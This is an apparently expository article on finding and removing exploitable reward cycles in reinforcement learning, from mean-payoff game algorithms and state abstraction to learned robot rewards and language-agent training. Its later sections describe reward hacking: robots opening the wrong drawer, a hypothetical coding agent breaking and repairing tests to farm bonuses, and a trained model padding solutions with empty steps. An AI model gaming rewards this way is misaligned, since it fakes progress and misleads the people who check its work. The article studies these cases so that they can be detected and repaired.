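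The agent can secure a value if the reverse condition holds, meaning that r(u, v) ≥ Φ(u) − Φ(v) for every arrow at the opponent's states and at least one arrow at each of the agent's. In this game, the potentials Φ(A, B, C, D) = (3/2, 0, 1, −3/2) prove both bounds.

| Arrow | Who chooses | Reward − 1/2 | Φ(u) − Φ(v) | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | No choice | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B → A | Opponent | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
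| B → C | Opponent | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| C → D | Agent | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C → A | Agent | −4.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| D → B | No choice | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

Both players' optimal choices have zero slack. The agent would lose 4 points by going from C to A, and the opponent would give away 1.5 by going from B to C. If states have different values, the certificate must list each state's value as well as its potential.

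Finding these potentials is harder than checking them. At each of the opponent's states, at least one of several inequalities must hold, but a linear program can only require all of them to hold. The linear programs for a single agent therefore don't apply directly.

Dorfman and Zwick show that the potentials contain essential information. Finding optimal strategies for a mean-payoff game from its values alone is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to polynomial factors, whereas in a discounted game the values are enough to find the best arrows. The four-state game gives some idea why, because every state has a value of 1/2 and the values therefore don't help in choosing between arrows.

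Their proof turns any game into one whose values are all zero. They build a second version of the game in which every state has the original game's highest value, and a third in which every state has the negative of that value. Combining the two gives a game in which every value is the average of these numbers, which is zero. Knowing the combined game's values therefore doesn't help, but its optimal strategies reveal the original game's highest value and some of the states that have it. Removing those states and repeating the process eventually solves the whole game.

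Even knowing one player's optimal strategy doesn't make the other's easy to find. For example, a game whose values are all zero can be modified so that the opponent can leave from any of its states to a resting state with zero payoff. Always leaving is then optimal for the opponent, but knowing this tells us nothing about the original game. The agent still has to find a strategy that would be optimal in the original game, because the opponent might stay.

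### Strategy improvement

Strategy improvement extends Howard's policy iteration to two players by adding a step to each round. Before calculating the averages and potentials, the algorithm finds the opponent's best reply to the agent's current strategy.

Suppose the agent starts by going from C to A. The opponent's best reply is to go from B to C, which gives an average of −1/3. The potentials of A, B, C and D are then 7/3, 0, −4/3 and −2/3. At C, going to D scores 3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = 8/3, compared with −4/3 for going to A, so the agent switches to D. The opponent now turns back at B, and the average rises to 1/2. The certificate table lists the new potentials, and no further switch helps.

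Each round is fast because finding the opponent's best reply is a one-player problem; the difficulty is the number of rounds. Loff and Skomra say these algorithms work very well in practice, but cite constructions from 2011 onwards on which the standard versions take exponentially many rounds. A randomized version by Henrik Björklund and Sergei Vorobyov does better in the worst case, although its running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

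The difficulty largely disappears if the agent discounts at a moderate rate, because strategy improvement solves discounted games in time polynomial in the size of the graph and 1/(1 − γ), which is only 100 at γ = 0.99. The difficult cases are average payoffs and discount factors extremely close to 1.

### The search for a polynomial-time algorithm

Zwick and Paterson asked in 1996 whether any algorithm could solve mean-payoff games in polynomial time. When Ohlmann wrote in March 2026, the question was still open, and nobody had even a deterministic subexponential algorithm, one whose running time grows more slowly than 2 raised to any fixed positive multiple of n. The table includes the best bounds Ohlmann lists from that time, along with Zwick and Paterson's algorithm and the two advances that followed.

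| Algorithm | Worst-case time |
|---|---|
| Zwick and Paterson (1996), exact values | O(mn³W) |
| Brim and colleagues (2011), sign of the values | O(nmW log W) |
| Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan (1988), with a later analysis | O(m2^(n/2) log W) |
| Björklund and Vorobyov (2007), randomized | 2^O(√(n log n)) log W |
| OpenAI (September 2026) | Quasipolynomial |
| Algorithm reported by Kalai (November 2026) | Polynomial |

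The 1988 method repeatedly adds potential-based bonuses with γ = 1, which leave the total of every cycle unchanged. If no cycle sums to zero, suitable bonuses divide the graph into a region where the opponent can keep every later reward at or below zero and a region where the agent can keep every later reward at or above zero. A state's region gives the sign of its value, so potential-based shaping can solve the game as well as repair its rewards.

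Ohlmann's own algorithm looks for such bonuses recursively. It starts from the smaller of two sets: the states where the opponent can immediately force a negative reward, and those where the agent can immediately get a positive one. It then works backwards through the graph, solving smaller games and comparing the ways out of them. Each pass either settles part of the graph or reduces the number of states where the immediate rewards need more work. Ohlmann thinks the algorithm may run in subexponential time but doesn't prove it.

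In September 2026, OpenAI released a deterministic algorithm that takes *quasipolynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it among results on mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. In a parity game, the winner depends on which of the numbers attached to the states keep recurring. Quasipolynomial algorithms for parity games had existed since 2017, but their techniques had not led to large improvements for mean-payoff games.

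Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reached a similar bound with a more general method. Value iteration for a discounted game is a contraction, meaning that each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together. The game's values are the update's fixed point, the one set of estimates it leaves unchanged. Repeating the update finds these values very slowly when γ is extremely close to 1.

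Their algorithm keeps a box that contains the fixed point, with one dimension for each state. Each round shortens every side of the box by an eighth, either by raising its lower limit or by reducing its upper one. After about 52 rounds, each side is a thousandth of its original length.

The hard part is deciding which limit to move. The algorithm splits the dimensions into a narrow half and a wide half, and solves each half recursively while holding the other at the center of the box. This gives a reliable answer only when the fixed point is extremely close to one of the limits, so the algorithm combines many such answers by majority vote, using a machine learning method called boosting.

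If the number of digits of accuracy required is polynomial in n, the running time is exp(O(log³ n)). For 1,000 states and a hidden constant of 1, this would be about 10¹⁴³ operations. The exponential bound of 2^(n/2) gives about 10¹⁵⁰, so the quasipolynomial bound is hardly more useful to an auditor at this size. With 4,000 arrows and whole-number rewards up to 100, Brim and colleagues' bound is only about 3 billion operations, again ignoring constant factors.

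On November 28, Kalai reported a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information. In such a game, one player's gain is the other's loss, the next state can depend on chance as well as the players' moves, and the players take turns and see everything that has happened.

Ordinary mean-payoff games are also covered, through known reductions. Soleymani and Farina explain that turn-based stochastic games with discounted, average or final payoffs are equivalent, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them yields polynomial-time algorithms for the others. Deterministic mean-payoff games reduce to these games. The equivalence assumes that the discount factor is part of the input, since games with a fixed discount factor already had polynomial-time algorithms. Kalai's description doesn't extend to games where both players move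 simultaneously. For discounted games of that kind, Soleymani and Farina's method approximates the values in quasipolynomial time.

Papers from before November 28 are therefore out of date on whether these games can be solved in polynomial time. In October, Dorfman and Zwick still called this a major open problem, as did Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo. Dorfman and Zwick added that their reductions remained meaningful after OpenAI's announcement because the announced algorithm wasn't yet polynomial. Now that a polynomial-time algorithm is available, finding strategies from the values is no longer a separate obstacle in theory. Their result is still a reason for an audit to keep the potentials as well as the values.

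### Why hard cases are rare

The two October 2026 papers on smoothed analysis explain why strategy improvement is usually fast. They assume that an adversary chooses the graph and the rewards, and that small random noise then changes each reward. Loff and Skomra showed in 2024 that a version of strategy improvement takes polynomial time after such noise, but only for graphs in which the two players can't trap each other in separate regions. Both October papers extend this result to every graph.

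The algorithm solves discounted games with γ increasingly close to 1. In the worst case, 1 − γ may have to be exponentially small before the discounted game and the mean-payoff game have the same optimal strategies. When random noise is added to the rewards, a polynomially small 1 − γ is usually enough, and strategy improvement solves games with such discount factors in polynomial time.

Loff and Skomra prove that the algorithm is fast with high probability, and Asadi and colleagues also bound its average running time. The average is harder to bound because a few extremely slow cases could make it exponential. The noise is part of the problem, so an algorithm that gets an unlucky draw can't restart with another. Christ and Yannakakis's construction rules out the same result for strategy improvement with random transitions.

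Loff and Skomra also give three forms of value iteration with the same kind of guarantee. The simplest form moves each estimate only part of the way to its new value. This prevents the back-and-forth seen in the four-state table, where the entry for A went from 2 to 1 to 3 to 2.

Reward schemes often contain round numbers and exact ties, so an auditor can't assume that they resemble noisy ones, but could add noise deliberately. If no reward changes by more than ε, neither does any cycle mean or the value of the game. With whole-number rewards, noise of less than 1/(2n) per reward would therefore still let the auditor tell a value of zero from a positive one. But the guaranteed running time grows as the noise shrinks relative to the rewards, so the bound is polynomial in n and W, like Zwick and Paterson's.

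### What polynomial time changes

For a graph that fits in memory, the polynomial-time algorithm's running time grows with the number of digits in the rewards, not with their size. In a graph with 1,000 states and 4,000 arrows, giving rewards up to 100 to six decimal places instead of as whole numbers raises W from 100 to 10⁸, and Brim and colleagues' bound rises from about 3 billion operations to about 10¹⁶. A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use, since a running time of n¹⁰ would mean 10³⁰ operations for 1,000 states.

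The algorithm helps much less when the graph is huge, because its running time is polynomial in the number of states. If each state is described by 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 10³⁰ possible states, so checking each one even once is impossible.

Working from the environment's rules instead of its full graph can't always avoid this. Generalized chess, played on an n-by-n board, has short rules but exponentially many positions. It becomes a mean-payoff game if a win leads to a resting state that earns 1 per step, a loss leads to one that earns −1, and every other move earns 0. Deciding who wins is known to require exponential time in n. So no algorithm can solve every mean-payoff game in time polynomial in the length of its rules.

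An auditor can sometimes prove that a loop is profitable without seeing the whole graph. Suppose the agent has a strategy that keeps it inside a small set of states, and the opponent has no arrow leading out of that set. If every cycle the opponent can still choose there has a positive mean, the agent can profit forever once it enters. To prove that no profitable loop exists, however, the auditor needs a certificate that covers every state the agent can reach.

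## Cycle detection in large and learned environments

The algorithms for graphs, MDPs and games all need a complete list of states. An environment with 40 yes-or-no features has 2⁴⁰ states, about a trillion, so storing one number for each, as Bellman–Ford does, would take almost nine terabytes. Robots are harder because their features are continuous. One simulated humanoid, described below, observes 38 numbers at each step, and dividing the range of each into ten intervals would give 10³⁸ states.

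Most simulators have no explicit graph. They are programs that take a state and an action and return the next state and the reward. An auditor can run the program and perhaps read its code, but can't list the graph's edges.

When an environment graph is too large to search in full, an auditor can merge states until it is small enough, or analyse the rules that produce the reward. Either method can prove that there are no exploitable reward cycles. Searching recorded runs or training an agent to look for cycles can find them, but cannot prove that none exist.

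### Merging states

The auditor builds a smaller graph, called an abstraction, by sorting the states into groups and drawing one node per group. Group G gets an arrow to group H if any state in G has an arrow to any state in H, and its label is the highest reward on any of those arrows. Arrows between two states in the same group become an arrow from the group to itself.

*If the small graph has no positive cycle, the large graph has none either.*

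This holds because replacing each state in a cycle of the large graph with its group gives a closed route in the small graph. Each step of that route has at least as much reward as the original step. The small graph has no positive cycle, so the route's total reward is at most zero, and so is the original cycle's.

A valid certificate Φ for the small graph also certifies the full graph if the auditor gives every state the potential of its group. For an arrow from u in G to v in H, the reward is at most the label on the merged arrow, which is at most Φ(G) − Φ(H). Eight potentials can therefore be enough to certify a graph with a trillion states. The same argument works for the discounted certificate. It also works when outcomes are random, if each possible outcome gets its own arrow, but the auditor is then treating chance outcomes as choices and would report a losing slot machine as profitable.

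*Abstraction-Refinement Based Optimal Control with Regular Objectives* (2015) labels merged arrows by the same rule. In *Quantitative Abstraction Refinement*, Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna (2013) put the numbers on states instead of arrows and show that the highest long-run average in the small system is never below the true one.

The cycle reward in the grouped graph can be far above that in the full graph, however. Suppose a robot tidies a room, its state has 40 features, and it earns 1 for putting a box on a shelf and 0 for taking it off. Grouping the states by whether the box is on the shelf gives a graph with two nodes, "on" and "off". Going from "off" to "on" and back earns 1 in total, so this graph has a positive cycle.

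But suppose the box starts on the shelf with a latch open, and the latch locks permanently when the robot puts the box back. The robot can then collect the bonus only once, so the cycle is a false alarm. Splitting "on" into "on, open" and "on, latched" removes the cycle, because "off" now leads only to "on, latched", which the robot cannot leave. This three-node graph is enough to prove that the robot cannot collect the bonus forever from any state of the latch, the box and the other 38 features.

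Software verification has long used this kind of repair. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues analyse each error found in the small model and refine the model if the error is spurious. Černý and colleagues extend the method to averages. Their algorithm takes the route with the highest average in the small graph and checks whether the large system can follow it. If not, it splits a group to rule out that route. It has to start with the best route because removing one with a lower average would leave the estimate unchanged. If an auditor runs out of time, the current estimate is still a valid upper bound on the highest average in the large system.

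In one example, the true average is 3 but the abstraction gives 10, because grouping the state of weight 10 with a neighbour gives the group an edge to itself. In another, a program repeats a high-weight step exactly ten times, but the abstract graph can repeat it forever, and correcting this takes ten splits. Storing the maximum number of consecutive steps a run can spend in each group corrects the error immediately, although with this method a refinement sometimes makes the estimate worse.

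Arrows from a group to itself also cause false alarms about safe bonuses. In the repaired corridor with γ = 1, stepping from S0 to S1 earns 1 and stepping back loses 1. If the auditor merges S0 and S1, only the 1 is kept, and the group appears to earn a point per step. Grouping states by their potential avoids this because every arrow between two given groups then has the same bonus. If a bonus depends on only three of the 40 features, grouping by those three also gives exact labels, with eight nodes.

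The proof requires the true maximum on every merged arrow. An auditor can often read that maximum from the reward code, but a sample of transitions may not include it. *Data-driven Abstractions with Probabilistic Guarantees for Linear PETC Systems* (2022) builds its small graph from data about a class of control systems, so its guarantee holds with a stated probability.

### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that somebody has to program the reward function, so there is little reason to treat it as a black box. The paper represents the function as a *reward machine*, a small automaton that changes state when certain events occur and gives rewards with each transition. A labelling function identifies which events occur at each step of the environment.

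In the office example, the machine stays in its initial state until the agent gets coffee. It then moves to a second state, where reaching the office earns 1 and ends the run. Breaking a decoration ends the run without a reward. The same step into the office can therefore earn 1 or 0, depending on whether the agent has coffee. For the reward to depend only on the current state, that state must include both the environment's state and the machine's.

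When rewards depend only on events, the reward machine is a graph, usually a small one, with a reward on each edge. Karp's algorithm or Bellman–Ford can check it exactly for positive cycles. The machine is also an abstraction of the full problem that groups together all environment states with the same machine state. If the machine has no positive cycle, the agent can't find one in any environment.

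A positive cycle in the machine may be impossible to complete in the environment. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 1 for picking up coffee, and spilling the coffee returns the machine to its initial state without a penalty. The machine then has a cycle that earns 1 every two events. If nothing in the office can make the agent spill its coffee, the agent can't complete the cycle. If the agent can spill it, the reward per step still depends on how far the agent must travel. A lap of 20 steps, for example, earns only 0.05 per step.

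Reward machines can also remove a loop. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) includes one for patrolling four rooms, A, B, C and D, in order. If such a machine gives a point only for entering the next room in the sequence, the patrol robot from an earlier example can't earn anything by stepping on and off one checkpoint, and the only positive cycle left is the full round it was meant to patrol.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses the environment to build the reward machine. The construction requires knowledge of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities. It selects end components in which the agent can satisfy the specification forever, and gives a reward of 1 for each step there. An agent that enters one and then deviates from the prescribed actions earns no further reward. Every run with a long-run average reward of 1 must therefore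 stay in an intended loop.

A reward machine has finite memory, so it can't represent novelty bonuses based on unbounded counts of visits to a state. An audit of the machine also depends on correct labels. If a faulty detector reports coffee at an empty table, the machine rewards an event that never happened. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses unreliable observations, and *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) studies attackers who deliberately hide events from a trained agent.

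### Searching recorded runs

Recorded runs are the easiest place to look for loops. The auditor stores each visited state with the total reward so far. When a run returns to a stored state, the difference between the two totals is the reward for that loop. If transitions are deterministic, a positive difference proves that a positive cycle exists. The auditor can also combine the transitions from all runs into one graph and run Bellman–Ford on it, which may reveal a loop that no single run completed.

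The stored state has to be complete. In the boat race, the targets reappear after a delay, so a boat that returns to the same spot before they reappear is in a different state. When outcomes are random, a single lap may gain reward by luck, so the auditor has to average over many laps.

Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, uses such returns to estimate the value of a single state under a fixed policy. If G is the discounted reward from one lap and L is its length, the value is

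V(s) = E[G] / (1 − E[γᴸ])

where E denotes an average. A lap from S0 to S1 and back earns 1 in two steps, which gives the earlier value of 1/(1 − γ²). After n steps of data, the error is of order √(τ/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where τ is the expected time to reach the state from the worst starting point. A state that takes 10,000 steps to reach therefore needs about 100 times as much data as one that takes 100.

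Finding no loop in sampled runs is weak evidence that the environment has none. If 1,000 independent runs contain no loop, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of such runs would contain one. That bound applies only to the agent that produced the runs. If reaching a loop takes 20 correct left-or-right choices, an agent that chooses at random reaches it about once in a million attempts, but a trained agent may reach it every time.

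An agent can also check for loops while it learns. Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015), in *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning*, study a simple learner that remembers the states it has visited since its last reward. When it returns to one of them, it picks an arbitrary new action for that state. They prove that the learner eventually settles on a policy for every task in which some policy is guaranteed to reach a reward, provided it keeps exploring all its options. But their tasks give rewards only at goals. If a shaping bonus also cleared the memory, each lap that earned the bonus would erase the record of the previous lap. The agent should therefore clear its memory only when it finishes the task.

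### Training an agent to find loops

A learning algorithm searches for high reward, so an auditor can use one to detect exploitable cycles. The auditor removes the task reward, trains an agent on the bonus alone, and looks for long episodes in which the bonus rises while task success does not.

Changing the time limit helps separate loops from one-off gains. In the corridor with the original bonus, pacing earns 50 points in 100 steps and 100 points in 200. With the undiscounted potential-based bonus, no run from S0 can earn more than 2, however long it lasts. A total that grows in proportion to the limit is a strong sign of a loop. The auditor should then replay the lap with the task reward and penalties included, since these may make the lap unprofitable.

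As with recorded runs, a negative result is weak evidence that no loop exists. The agent may have explored too little, and another algorithm or random seed might find one.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) automates a more general search for exploits in text-based tasks. It trains a "Hacker" to exploit a learned reward and an "Auditor" network to distinguish exploits from good responses. Exploits and good responses can both score highly, so the Auditor uses the reward model's internal representations as well as its scores.

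Monitoring the success rate can also fail. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle one of several drawers, using reward models that score camera images. Before training, the robots opened the right drawer in 17.2 percent of attempts and a wrong one in 14.1 percent. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
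|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

An auditor checking for reward that rose while success stayed flat would have found nothing wrong with either reward model. Robometer's accuracy also looked good overall, since it scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but this fell to 54 percent when the failure was opening the wrong drawer.

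Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces. Most early failures barely moved any drawer and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. This suggests scoring the untrained robot's attempts before training to see which kinds of failure score higher than the alternatives. In a block-stacking task, this check correctly identified the one arrangement of three in which Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong block. In that arrangement, the rate of wrong-block stacking rose from 20 to 69 percent.

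The repair in the last row of the table scores each attempt on images that show the objects not named in the instruction back in their original places. Training on Robometer also raised the wrong-drawer rate on a physical robot arm, from 8.3 percent to 24.2 percent.

Opening the wrong drawer is a one-off exploit, so no cycle detector would have caught it. An audit that relies on training an agent should therefore classify the failures and count each kind separately.

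### A humanoid learns to run

Where a search for cycles is impossible, a designer can use potential-based shaping, which doesn't need one. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the number of states, as long as the potential is bounded. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this form of shaping is useful on a complex robot.

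In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run at commanded speeds by controlling ten leg joints. The baseline reward combined terms for speed and turning with penalties for effort, jerky movement and falling. They compared this baseline with two shaped versions, which both added terms for upright posture, body height and leg alignment. Direct shaping gave the robot the values of these added terms at every step, while potential-based shaping gave it only the change in their values between steps.

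Each version had ten training runs of 1,000 iterations, with 4,096 simulated robots per run. Jeon and colleagues judged all three versions by the baseline reward alone. Potential-based shaping gave slightly higher final returns and only slightly faster learning. Its variance between runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline.

The clearest advantage of potential-based shaping was that it was much less sensitive to the weight of each shaping term, which they varied from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When direct bonuses had large weights, the robots sacrificed running to collect them. A reward for staying upright did particular harm, because a runner has to lean into turns. The direct height bonus also kept the body at an average of 0.596 metres, almost exactly its target of 0.60, while the potential-based version let it rise to 0.639.

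The experiment did not strictly preserve the optimal policies. Using the agent's discount factor of 0.99 in the shaping formula made learning unstable, so Jeon and colleagues used 1 in that formula instead. By the earlier formula for mismatched discounts, this leaves an extra reward of 0.01 times the potential at each step. With their weights, the extra reward is 100 to 500 times smaller than the corresponding direct bonus, which may be why it did little visible harm. The benchmark is good evidence that potential-based rewards are easier to tune, but weaker evidence about loops, which it did not test for.

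A newer humanoid benchmark, *Fiatlux* (2026), applies the same idea to a task with an end, in which the robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb. The robot can earn at most 5, 10, 5 and 10 points from the four progress bonuses, however long the episode lasts. A bonus for every step with the new bulb in place would have rewarded the robot for waiting until time ran out. The benchmark also logs each reward term separately, which makes it easier to trace an exploit to its source.

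### Loops in a learned world model

Some agents learn a model of the environment and practise inside it. An auditor could search this *world model* for loops, but its graph may differ from the real environment's.

Suppose the ledge in the earlier corridor gives way one time in five. With the bonus for leaving S0 removed, pacing between S1 and S2 is worth 5 points on average and walking to Goal is worth 12, so the best policy is to finish. If the training data for a model includes only ten steps back from the ledge, there is an 11 percent chance that none of them ends in a fall. A model trained on data without falls contains a false loop, in which the agent can pace forever and earn a point every two steps. A model trained only on agents that walk straight to the goal may instead leave out a real loop, because it has no data on steps back.

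*RENEW* (2026) uses the term *model exploitation* for when a policy's high returns come from a model's mistakes and don't carry over to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a stricter definition, based on hackability, in which one policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in the real environment. It proves that, as with rewards, the set of all stationary policies contains such a pair in all but trivial cases. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies doesn't rule out such pairs.

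Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also bounds their size. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that for any action, the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most δ. Then the model and reality can't both favour opposite policies by more than ε if

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

Keeping reversals below one point requires δ < 1/100 at γ = 0.9 and δ < 1/10,000 at γ = 0.99. The γ values that make loops attractive therefore also require the most accurate models.

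Planning over short horizons also helps in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns over 30 test episodes of a task in which a two-link arm has to swing upwards. The paper suggests that the differences were small because the agent plans only a few steps ahead and replans at every step. The comparison covers only one task, and other models may be less accurate.

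Robot policies that train inside video-like world models face a similar problem, because errors in the imagined images can produce false rewards. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to imagined sequences that contain strong signs of such errors, and RENEW is designed to correct the model using preferences. A loop found in a world model may not exist in the real environment. An audit can check by running one lap there, or several if outcomes are random.

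### Errors in a learned reward

Many recent robot systems also learn the reward, usually by training a network to estimate progress from images. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes that such estimates can help detect when a robot has stalled or gone backwards. Whether the estimates can create reward cycles depends on how a program turns them into rewards.

Using the estimate as a potential is safest, because errors in a bounded potential can slow learning but can't make a loop profitable. *Event2Reward* (2026) freezes its progress network during training, rewards the discounted difference between successive estimates, and sets the potential to zero at the end of a run. It also trains the network to lower its estimate when the robot loses progress, because otherwise the bonus could encourage such setbacks.

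If a network predicts the bonus for each step directly, its errors no longer have to cancel around a cycle. Suppose the intended bonus totals at most zero around every cycle, and the network is wrong by at most ε per step. A cycle of k steps can then earn at most kε. With ε = 0.01, a ten-step lap can earn at most 0.1, but repeating it for 1,000 steps can earn up to 10 points, as much as the corridor's goal.

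A network tends to repeat the same error in the same place, so its errors are less likely to average out than purely random ones, which mostly would. An agent that maximizes reward will look for laps where the errors are positive. A penalty greater than ε on every step would make all such laps unprofitable, but would also penalize slow, legitimate routes.

The same problem can affect a learned potential if the program evaluates each state twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves. Camera noise may make the two estimates differ. If each is within ε of the true value, the false gain can reach 2ε per step. The program can prevent this by following Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials, which is to store the estimate from arrival and subtract it on departure.

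*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deals with accumulating errors differently. Its network compares two sets of images and predicts a "hop". A forward hop is the fraction of the remaining distance the robot has covered, and a backward hop is the fraction of its progress it has lost.

For example, suppose a robot moves back and forth between progress levels of 0.5 and 0.6. The correct hops are 0.2 forward and −0.167 back. If the network predicts each hop 0.01 too high, the estimated progress at the lower level rises by about 0.01 on the first lap, then rises by less each lap and levels off at about 0.53. If the network instead predicted plain differences in progress with the same error, the estimate would rise by 0.02 on every lap and pass 1 after 25 laps.

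To limit the remaining drift, Tan and colleagues average this running estimate with two others, one measured from the start of the task and one from the goal. When these two estimates disagree, the robot is probably in an unfamiliar situation, and an optional check then gives the new estimate little weight. After adapting to a new task from a single demonstration, the system raised a robot's success rate from near zero to 95 percent in about 150 attempts.

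Learned rewards are often unreliable in unfamiliar states. *ProgAgent* (2026) warns that a network may predict progress in unexplored states that look familiar, and adds adversarial training to counter this. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that progress estimates may stay high after a wrong move. Its model instead predicts how the scene should change during a successful attempt and rewards the robot for matching that change. This reward is not a difference between potentials, so the shaping theorem doesn't cover it and its loops still need checking.

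## Reward loops in language-agent training

A language agent is a language model that repeatedly writes text, calls a tool such as a command line or a database, and reads the output. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, and some add process rewards, which score intermediate steps as well as the final result. An auditor searching these rewards for loops first has to decide what counts as a state.

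### Transcripts as states

The state is usually the whole transcript. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) and *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) both define a state as the problem plus every step the model has written so far, and an action as the next step.

A transcript only grows, so an agent whose state is the full transcript can never return to an earlier state. The environment graph is therefore a tree, and Bellman–Ford would find no reward cycles in it, even if the agent earned a point for every "hello".

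The tree also makes every undiscounted bonus look potential-based. Only one path leads to each transcript, so the transcript's potential can be the sum of the bonuses along that path, and each bonus is then the difference between two potentials. But the potential must also be zero at the end of the run, and this condition fails unless the last step subtracts all the bonuses the agent has collected.

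Loops appear once the auditor summarizes the situation each transcript leads to and merges transcripts with the same summary. For a coding agent, the summary could be the contents of the files, or just which tests pass. An edit followed by its reversal then forms a loop. Summaries can produce false alarms, so the auditor should check that the agent can actually repeat the loop.

The summary also has to leave out anything that only rises or only falls, like the visit counts behind novelty bonuses. In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) train a controller that chooses an agent's next operation, such as checking or revising a draft. Its state includes the previous operations and the remaining budget. Both help the controller decide, but an auditor who included the budget in the summary would miss any loop, because the budget only falls.

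### Breaking and repairing tests

Suppose an agent has to repair a program with ten tests, six of which pass at the start. Each edit takes one step. Submitting a program that passes all ten tests earns a reward of 1, and any submission ends the run. To speed up learning, the designer adds 0.1 for each test that newly passes but subtracts nothing when a test breaks.

The agent earns a reward of 1.4 in five steps by making four edits and submitting. But once all the tests pass, it can earn another 0.1 every two steps by breaking a test and repairing it. With a limit of 100 steps and no discounting, doing this 47 times before submitting raises the total to 6.1.

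The agent can earn more per lap by adding a stray bracket that stops the program from running and makes all ten tests fail, then deleting it so that all ten pass again. Each lap takes two steps and earns 1, the same rate as the corridor loop, and 47 laps raise the total to 48.4. As in the earlier examples with a step limit, the agent still finishes the task, here on step 99.

In real software projects, most tests usually pass before the agent starts. *CodeLift* (2026) points out that a reward for the share of passing tests therefore comes mostly from keeping existing functions intact, and little of it comes from making the change the user asked for. Under the faulty bonus, these tests would also give the agent the most opportunities to earn reward by making them fail and then pass again.

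One solution is to subtract 0.1 for each passing test that the agent breaks. The bonus then equals the change in a potential, defined as 0.1 times the number of passing tests, so each cycle of breaking and fixing tests earns zero. Over a whole run, the agent earns 0.1 times the net increase in passing tests.

If the program never takes this amount back, it acts as partial credit, which can change the best policy. Suppose a safe patch always passes eight tests, while a bold rewrite passes all ten with probability 0.15 and four otherwise. Only the rewrite can solve the task, but it earns 0.04 on average, while the safe patch earns 0.20. Setting the potential to zero at the end fixes this, as Yi and Song prove for runs with a fixed step limit and no discounting. Every run then has a total bonus of −0.6, and the rewrite is better by 0.15 on average.

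A second repair is to reward the agent only when the number of passing tests exceeds its previous best in the run. If the state includes the best so far, this bonus is potential-based, with a potential of 0.1 times that best. The best can never fall, so the agent can earn at most 0.4. However, an agent that reaches nine passing tests and then breaks five keeps its bonus unless the program takes it back at the end. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that one-time milestone bonuses stop repeated collection but can still change which runs the agent prefers.

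*MIST-RL* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to train a model that writes software tests. A valid test earns a positive reward only if it adds something the earlier tests missed. A redundant test receives a penalty that grows with each further test in the sequence.

The third repair is a cap on the total bonus. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), an agent earns 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a total of 1, in addition to 1 for success or −1 for failure. The cap is meant to stop the model from repeating meaningless calls, and it ensures that a success always earns more than a failure. But an agent that needs three calls still gains 0.7 by making ten, and with the bonus at full weight, this gain would offset a drop of up to 35 percentage points in its chance of success.

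| Scheme | Reward for breaking and repairing one test | Largest bonus in 100 steps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bonus | 0.1 | 47.4 | The agent loops until just before the limit |
| Charge for undoing | 0 | 0.4 | Partial credit favours safe failures, unless the last step takes it back |
| New best only | 0 | 0.4 | The same, and later damage costs no bonus |
| Cap of 0.5 | 0.1 until the cap | 0.5 | The agent pads its work up to the cap |

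### Process rewards that paid for padding

The clearest evidence of a reward loop comes from mathematics problems rather than tool use. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on a reward for correct answers plus the sum of its process rewards, which are scores that a second model, the process reward model, gave to each step.

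The step labels for this second model came from another language model, which completed each partial solution eight times. A step counted as correct if any completion reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing can therefore count as correct as long as the problem is still solvable, so padding can score well.

The trained model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and some later steps were a single word or an emoji. In one example, "Understand pattern" scored 0.98, "Solve" scored 0.93, and even "Step ready" scored 0.12. The return for this solution was 146.42, while the reward for a correct answer was only 5. At 0.12 each, 42 empty steps would match that reward.

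If the state is what the model has worked out so far, a step that adds nothing earns a positive reward and returns to the same state, forming a positive reward cycle of length one.

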